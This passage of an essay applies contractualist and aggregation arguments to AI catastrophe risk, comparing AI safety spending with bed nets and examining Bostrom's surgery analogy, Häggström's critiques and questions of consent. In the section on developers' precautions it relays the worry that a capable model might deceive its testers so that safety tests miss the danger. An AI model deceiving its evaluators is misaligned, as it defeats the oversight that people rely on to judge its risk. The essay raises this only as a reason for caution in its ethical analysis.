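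The panel's forecasts give a rough idea of whether a policy could achieve that. The median risk forecast for 2050 is four percentage points higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. If the speed of progress caused the whole gap, a policy that made slow progress 12.5 percentage points more likely would lower the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point.

That gives each person a 1 in 200 claim if the catastrophe would kill everybody. If it would kill only 10% of people, the claim is 1 in 2,000, which is slightly weaker than the average claim to a net. So the ranking can depend on how deadly the catastrophe would be, even when everyone agrees on its probability.

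The gap between the two forecasts may also overstate how much a policy can reduce the risk. The experts were comparing two kinds of world, and the one with slower AI progress may be safer for reasons that no government controls. Slower progress would also delay any benefits AI brings to the people at risk. The median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but the forecast doesn't cover how much risk such a restriction would remove.

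Here is how the verdicts change, assuming that the policy costs $50 billion and that the alternative is to spend the same money on nets:

| View | $1 million grant or nets? | Policy or nets? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full aggregation | Grant | Policy |
| Non-aggregation, ex ante claims | Nets | Policy |
| Non-aggregation, ex post claims | Nets | Nets |
| Limited aggregation, with the Sacrifice Test | Nets | Policy |
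| Francis's rule | Grant | Policy |

An ex post non-aggregationist also favours the nets. The catastrophe would strike everyone or no one, so the policy has only a 0.5% chance of saving anybody, and nobody's claim to it is stronger than 0.5, while the nets will certainly save many lives.

Limited aggregationists can support the policy however they measure claims. A 1 in 200 risk of death seems large enough to pass the Sacrifice Test, and eight billion such claims together far outweigh the claims to nets.

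The ex ante non-aggregationist's support for the policy is less reassuring than it looks, because the policy ranks above the nets only if a net's benefit is also spread thinly, over many people who would mostly have survived without it. Suppose instead that one known patient will die without a treatment that costs $50 billion. That patient has a claim of 100, 200 times as strong as anyone's claim to the policy. The rule therefore ranks the patient's treatment above a policy that saves 40 million people in expectation.

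### A donation, a programme or a policy

If every grant were equally effective, 50,000 grants of $1 million would cut the risk by exactly half a percentage point, and the policy might consist only of these grants. Yet the full set of grants beats bed nets even though each grant loses to them when considered alone.

| Total spending | Fall in each person's risk from AI | Average fall in risk for a net recipient | Stronger ex ante claim |
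| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,800 | Nets |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,800 | Nets |
| $5.6 billion | About 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,800 | Tie |
| $50 billion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,800 | AI safety |

This happens because additional spending on AI safety helps the same eight billion people again, while additional spending on nets mostly helps different people. (This holds only up to a point, since $50 billion would buy nets for 18 billion people, more than are alive.) Combining the AI safety grants therefore strengthens everyone's claim, whereas combining the nets produces more claims of the same strength, which a non-aggregationist does not add together.

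Nets can be combined to some extent too. A young child who gets two, one after another, might gain 2 in 375, or about 1 in 190, which is slightly more than the policy offers. So the verdict at $50 billion changes again if we compare the policy with several years of nets for one child instead of a single net.

A full aggregationist can ignore this, because on these figures AI safety saves four times as many lives per dollar at every scale. But a finance ministry that followed the ex ante rule would reject AI safety funding if it voted on each grant separately and approve it if it voted on all the grants together. The ministry would need a reason to choose between the two procedures.

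Contractualism may supply a reason to judge a policy as a whole, since Scanlon's theory tests principles, and a principle covers many acts. Someone who faces a 5% risk of death could object to a principle that lets governments leave the risk where it is, even if no single grant would do much for them. But as with Curran's programmes of disaster prevention, a policy can be justified as a whole and still contain parts that achieve nothing.

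It seems most sensible to judge the options that the decision-maker can actually choose. A government can choose the entire policy, but a donor with $1 million controls only that donation. Even if 50,000 such donations would transform everyone's prospects, this one improves each person's chances by only one in 10 million, whether or not the others give. Donors might reply that they are paying their fair share of something humanity ought to do together, but the parents of a child who goes without a bed net could ask why that share should come out of the money for nets.

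Donating to a campaign for the policy also lowers each person's risk far less than the policy itself would. If $1 million has a 1 in 50,000 chance of persuading a government to adopt the policy, it lowers each person's risk by one in 10 million, the same as before.

For a legislator choosing between the AI policy and a national programme of nets, the policy stays ahead, because the legislator's limited influence reduces both claims by the same factor. If a vote has a one-in-1,000 chance of being decisive, it gives each person a claim of 1 in 200,000 for the AI policy and 1 in 1.8 million for the nets. Low influence counts against AI safety only when the decision-maker can deliver the alternative alone, as a donor can with nets.

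The case from living people's claims is therefore much stronger when we address it to those who set policy. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also thought that most of the responsibility lay with such groups: developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### What citizens could ask of their own government

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a case of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They think the longtermist argument is too demanding for a democracy, because it implies that we should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. They argue that governments should still spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it. In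 their view, a government that followed such an analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist government would.

Cost-benefit analysts start from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If people will pay $1,000 on average to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life.

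There are about 340 million Americans, so lowering their risk by one in 10 million prevents 34 American deaths in expectation, which is worth $340 million at $10 million per death prevented. The $1 million grant would therefore be an excellent use of American public money even if nobody else in the world counted and nobody else were ever born.

But this method still sums benefits across people. The $340 million consists of 340 million benefits worth $1 each. If the government had to choose between the grant and a $1 million treatment for one dying citizen, the analysis would favour the grant by 34 to one. Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations, but anti-aggregationists object to summing benefits across people regardless of when the benefits occur.

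Part of their case doesn't depend on summing benefits across people. If every American paid an equal share of the grant, each would pay about a third of a cent for protection worth $1. Since each person would gain more than they paid, nobody would have an ex ante claim against funding the grant this way. The grant lost to nets because the money would otherwise have bought nets, but here taxpayers would otherwise have kept it.

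Under real taxes, a 95-year-old may pay more than the protection is worth to them, and cost-benefit analysis allows this as long as other people gain more in total. The larger problem is that the government could instead spend the money it collects on the dying citizen, whose claim is as strong as ever. It is also not obvious that a rich country can ignore the child abroad who needs a bed net. Rethink Priorities accepts that fellow citizens might have somewhat stronger claims on us, but doubts that this could justify putting them ahead of people abroad who are far worse off.

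### If people alive now could live for centuries

Curran says the argument from aggregation counts only against reasons of beneficence, not against prudential reasons to care about the long term. *Prudential Longtermism* by Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen, which Curran cites, argues that the far future may matter most even on person-affecting views, because some people alive today could still be there to enjoy it. Anti-ageing treatments, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) or uploading minds to computers might extend a life enormously. If so, a person's expected wellbeing could depend mainly on what happens in the far future.

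Suppose you have 40 ordinary years left, plus a 1% chance of living another 10,000 if there is no catastrophe. That chance adds 100 expected years, so by dying early you would lose 140 expected years instead of 40. The grant therefore gives you about seven minutes of expected life instead of two.

This does little to help the grant compete with nets, because a child who dies of malaria also loses the chance of a very long life. If the child's chance is the same as yours, a net is now worth about 32 days to the child instead of 12, which is still thousands of times what the grant is worth to you.

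The case for the grant would be stronger if the child had no prospect of such a long life. Even then, the grant could match the original twelve days only for someone who stood to lose more than 300,000 expected years. We would also have to tell the parents that their child's claim was weaker because the family could never afford the treatment. Voorhoeve's rule would instead strengthen the child's claim, because it gives extra strength to the claims of people who are badly off.

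Prudential longtermism matters more when people are deciding for their own sake. $1 million is far too much for one person to pay for seven minutes. If eight billion people split the cost of the grant equally, each pays about an eightieth of a cent, and almost anyone should want it at that price. The prudential argument therefore supports policies that everyone pays for, much as Shulman and Thornley's does, but gives a private donor little reason to choose AI safety over bed nets.

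## Whether developers may expose living people to the risk

A donor who buys bed nets instead of funding AI safety leaves people exposed to a danger that already exists, while a company that builds a dangerous AI creates the danger. Most of us think the company is more to blame, even if both choices change each person's risk of death by the same amount.

### Endangering people and failing to protect them

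Contractualists can explain this because people may object to how others treat them as well as to what they lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism compares torture with a lightning strike that causes similar injuries. Torture is morally much worse because another person inflicts it. AI developers don't aim to hurt anyone, so the comparison is imperfect. But if their AI killed people, the victims would have a complaint about someone's conduct, unlike the victims of an asteroid.

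The two kinds of claim also differ in how much sacrifice they can require. Scanlon's Rescue Principle requires us to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so at a slight or moderate sacrifice. You may therefore refuse to spend your life savings on rescuing a stranger, but you may not kill a stranger to keep your savings. Similarly, a company might not have to give billions of dollars to malaria charities, but it can't justify putting people in serious danger by saying that it would otherwise lose billions.

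Developers often reply that a rival would build the same thing anyway. Suppose one company's withdrawal would lower everyone's risk only from 10% to 9.9%. If we measure complaints by the difference the company makes, each person has a complaint of 0.1 on a scale where certain death counts for 100. But every member of a firing squad could offer the same excuse, so it seems too generous to let each company rely on it.

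We can't forbid every act that puts others at risk, though. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that we may run someone over whenever we drive to work, so the fact that AI might kill people doesn't settle whether developers may build it. We also need to know what makes some risks acceptable.

### Drivers, farmers and hazardous waste

In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Bob benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver kills him. Judged ex post, by how things turned out, he would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, and his loss is greater than anyone's inconvenience under a ban. But in a large population, any useful activity that carries a risk of death will eventually kill somebody, so ex post justification would forbid every such activity. Scanlon favoured it in 1998, but he and most other contractualists now judge risks ex ante, by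 each person's prospects beforehand, or combine the two approaches. Ex ante, Bob has little to complain about, because he accepts a tiny risk in return for large benefits.

The case of Jeb is harder to answer. He is an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life, and debris from a passing plane kills him. Even ex ante, other people's flying puts him at risk without benefiting him. The encyclopedia's most promising reply is that we should assess a broader principle, which lets people pursue their own goals even if this sometimes exposes others to small risks. Jeb gains from living in a society that follows this principle.

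Fried (2012) is less hopeful, arguing in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles are disguised forms of aggregation, and that the others would rule out all action if we applied them to everyday conduct.

Contractualists also care about precautions and warnings. Suppose city officials must move hazardous waste, and some will escape but can seriously harm only people who go near the site. The officials may proceed if they take reasonable precautions and warn everyone to stay indoors. Someone who climbs the barriers out of curiosity has no complaint, because they had a good opportunity to avoid the harm. Scanlon's explanation is that we have reason to want what happens to us to depend on our own choices. For the same reason, the officials shouldn't move the waste in secret, even if secrecy would mean fewer injuries.

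Many people would add that the victims of risky activities should get compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why.

Very advanced AI does badly on most of these conditions:

| Condition | Air travel | Very advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The people at risk benefit | Most do, but Jeb doesn't | Possibly enormously, if everyone gets a share |
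| Reasonable precautions | Engineers test planes and learn from crashes | Tests may miss the danger, and a catastrophe may leave no chance to learn |
| An opportunity to avoid the harm | Passengers can stay at home | Nobody can |
| Compensation | Airlines can pay the victims' families | After extinction, nobody is left to pay or be paid |

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) is particularly critical of the precautions. No finite set of tests can cover every situation an AI model will meet in use, and a capable model might deceive its testers. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before releasing a model.

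A risk that looks tolerable once may also be intolerable if it is repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Contractualists assess principles, so they should consider the risk from the whole series of releases.

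### Bostrom's surgery

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save you five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing you and your family. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks such comparisons greatly understate the benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. Superintelligence might cure disease and ageing, so Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

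Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. In the simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they permanently face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. Compared with never launching, this raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

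which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Further models include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an optimal delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the delays fall to zero and 6.7 years.

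Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In the models, the best course is therefore often to move quickly until then and pause for some months or a few years before deployment. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by shifting development to less cooperative countries.

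The 40 years is an average, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy at birth. The main models thus treat humanity as one representative person, for whom the best choice is whatever gives the living the most years in total. The encyclopedia notes that ex ante contractualism threatens to collapse into utilitarianism when everyone faces the same risks and benefits. Averaging makes everyone's prospects look the same, so it has this effect.

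### Who gains and who loses

To find out who could complain, we have to ask what the gamble does for each person. Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a 10% chance of immediate death, and that you have *L* years left without it. If survival would give you *G* extra years, you break even when

0.9 × (*L* + *G*) = *L*, so *G* = *L*/9

The last column of the table shows what happens to each person's life expectancy if success adds five years to everyone's life.

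| Years left | Extra years needed to break even | Expected change if success adds five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 (a healthy child) | 8.9 | −3.5 |
| 40 | 4.4 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | +3.5 |
| 1 (a seriously ill patient) | 0.1, or about six weeks | +4.4 |

The person with the average 40 years left should take this gamble, but the child shouldn't. A healthy young adult may also have more to lose than a sick person of the same age. Bostrom separately acknowledges such conflicts and concludes that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch.

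A non-aggregationist who looks only at expected years will side with the patient, who gains 4.4 years while the child loses 3.5. But the child's claim is against being endangered, while the patient's is to be rescued from an illness the developers didn't cause. If claims against being endangered count for even 30% more than claims to be rescued, the child's claim is stronger.

People also disagree about how long to wait. Applying Bostrom's formula to individuals, with a risk that falls by a tenth each year, gives these optimal delays:

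| Years left | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
| 40 | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 10 | None | 4 months |

The formula assumes that a person's risk of dying from other causes stays constant. In reality, a child is very unlikely to die in the next few decades, so a child should want to wait even longer.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the badly off favours an earlier launch, because people with little time left are worse off. One could object that an 85-year-old has already had much more life than a child. Bostrom replies with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and it seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. But this doesn't settle whether a child has a stronger claim than an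 85-year-old, since they don't face the same total lifespan. If living far beyond 70 adds little to a life, the child has much more at stake. Bostrom agrees that this "full cup" view would justify significantly longer delays, but rejects it because people might value extra years greatly if they were healthy.

### If everyone stands to gain

On Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, there is no longer a conflict over whether to launch at all. At a 10% risk, everyone can expect 1,260 years, including the child who would otherwise have had 80. The child gains in expectation as long as the risk is below 94%. So if the alternative is never to launch, no one has a complaint under ex ante contractualism even against a launch that is far more likely than not to kill everyone.

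The rule is just as permissive when the benefits are small. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which seems a great many for a single product. But someone with 40 years left to live gains more expected life than they lose if the product adds more than 21 minutes.

Rüger's objection to the ex ante rule, based on the hostages in opaque boxes, is weaker here because a launch that kills everyone does not sacrifice some people for others.

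A better objection starts from Steuwer's argument that we should discount complaints by objective risk, not by our own ignorance. If the design of a finished AI already settles whether it would kill us, the 10% may largely reflect its developers' ignorance. Everyone might then have an almost undiscounted complaint against launching it. The developers couldn't tell whether they faced that complaint, but they would have a strong reason to find out first.

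The ex ante argument also depends on everyone sharing the benefits. Some commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubt that everyone would get the longer life, and another notes that many religious and conservative people find biological immortality repellent. People who got no treatment, or didn't want it, would be in Jeb's position, but at much greater risk. The freedom to pursue one's own goals does not seem to justify a 10% risk of death to someone who gains nothing. Other commenters fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which would give even people who welcome longer lives a reason to object.

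Finally, developers who don't launch now can usually launch later. Suppose we can launch now at a 10% risk or in ten years at a 1% risk. A patient with one year left can expect 1,260 years if we launch now and one year if we wait, so the patient loses 1,259 expected years if we wait. A child who is sure to survive the wait can expect 1,260 years if we launch now and 1,396 if we wait, so the child loses 136 expected years if we launch now.

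A non-aggregationist who follows the ex ante rule must launch now, even if there is only one such patient and everyone else is like the child. A full aggregationist would wait, though not by a wide margin. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait, losing roughly 780 billion expected years between them. The other 7.4 billion would gain about a trillion. A limited aggregationist would also wait if a loss of 136 expected years is relevant to a loss of 1,259. Without adding claims together, we could reach the same verdict only by treating claims against being endangered as more than nine times as strong as claims to be rescued.

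### Killing a tenth of humanity

The ex post verdict depends on how a catastrophe would unfold. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, success would add five, and claims are measured in years of life.

| What a launch would do | Ex ante | Ex post, with discounting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly kill a random 10% of people | Permitted: everyone expects 40.5 years instead of 40 | Forbidden: some people lose 40 years so that others can gain five |
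| Have a 10% chance of killing everyone | Permitted, for the same reason | Permitted: each person's claim against it is 10% of 40, or 4, and their claim in favour is 90% of 5, or 4.5 |

It is odd to forbid the certain death of a tenth of humanity while permitting a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, which would also prevent any future generations. A contractualist could avoid this by refusing to discount complaints for improbability. If everyone died, each person could then object to having lost 40 years of life for the chance of gaining five. But without discounting, Bob can also object to driving.

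Bostrom's model doesn't distinguish the two launches either. In a footnote, he says the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* infers that the simplest model would accept killing 97% of people to give the other 3% 1,400 years each. The arithmetic is right, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, more than the 40 people would otherwise have. An ex post theorist can't reject this deal by looking only at the size of the losses, because a survivor gains 1,360 years and a victim loses 40. They would have to give the victims extra weight, either because the victims end up worst off or because the launch kills them.

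### Whether extinction matters once the living are served

The main complaint in those comments is that Bostrom's model treats extinction as unimportant so long as people now alive do well. One critic says that caring less about future people than about present ones is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic argues that existing people care about the future of humanity, so an analysis of their interests should include that concern.

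Bostrom replies that we shouldn't adopt the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view, or be one faction in a "moral parliament" where different moral theories each have some influence. He also thinks governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they were neutral between all possible people. The critic answers that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

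Bostrom's reply is a reasonable defence of studying the view. It does less to defend the paper's unqualified statement that surgery is the appropriate analogy, since a failed operation doesn't cause human extinction. Critics can also object without assuming that the unborn have claims, by appealing to what living people want for their successors or to the impersonal value of humanity's survival.

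Another commenter tests how much such concerns would matter by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, this would extend the optimal delay from about 9 years to 20 and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. The 10% is again an average, and the loss is spread unevenly even if the trade looks good overall. On Bostrom's assumptions, the longer delay means that another 18% of the people alive today die before the launch. Each of them loses a good chance of a very long life, while many of the others lose nothing and become safer.

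### Asking the patient

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström similarly complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks most people wouldn't accept even a small risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and that it would be paternalistic to go ahead on the grounds that they were confused about their own interests.

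Contractualism is about what people *could* reasonably reject, so it doesn't require actual consent. But there are still reasons to ask people before a launch, even if it is in everyone's interest. We have reason to want a say in what happens to us, as in the case of the hazardous waste, and people can reasonably disagree with the developers' figures. If you have 40 years left and think that the risk is 50% and success would add five years, you expect the launch to shorten your life by more than 17 years.

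It is less clear whose consent would be enough. In the 2025 paper, Häggström describes a dilemma about large engineering projects. They become impossible if every person has a veto, but without one some people can't opt out, and it seems wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström's solution is collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. *Full speed ahead!* calls for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

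A majority vote wouldn't answer an anti-aggregationist's objection. If the passengers in Late Train voted to let the train run on, the man on the track would still have the same complaint. Likewise, if success would add only five years of life, a 10% risk is a good bet for anyone with fewer than 45 years left, which includes most adults. They could outvote the young, and children, who have the most to lose, couldn't vote. We could require the agreement of younger people as a separate group, but then the old and the ill could ask for a veto over any delay they are unlikely to survive.
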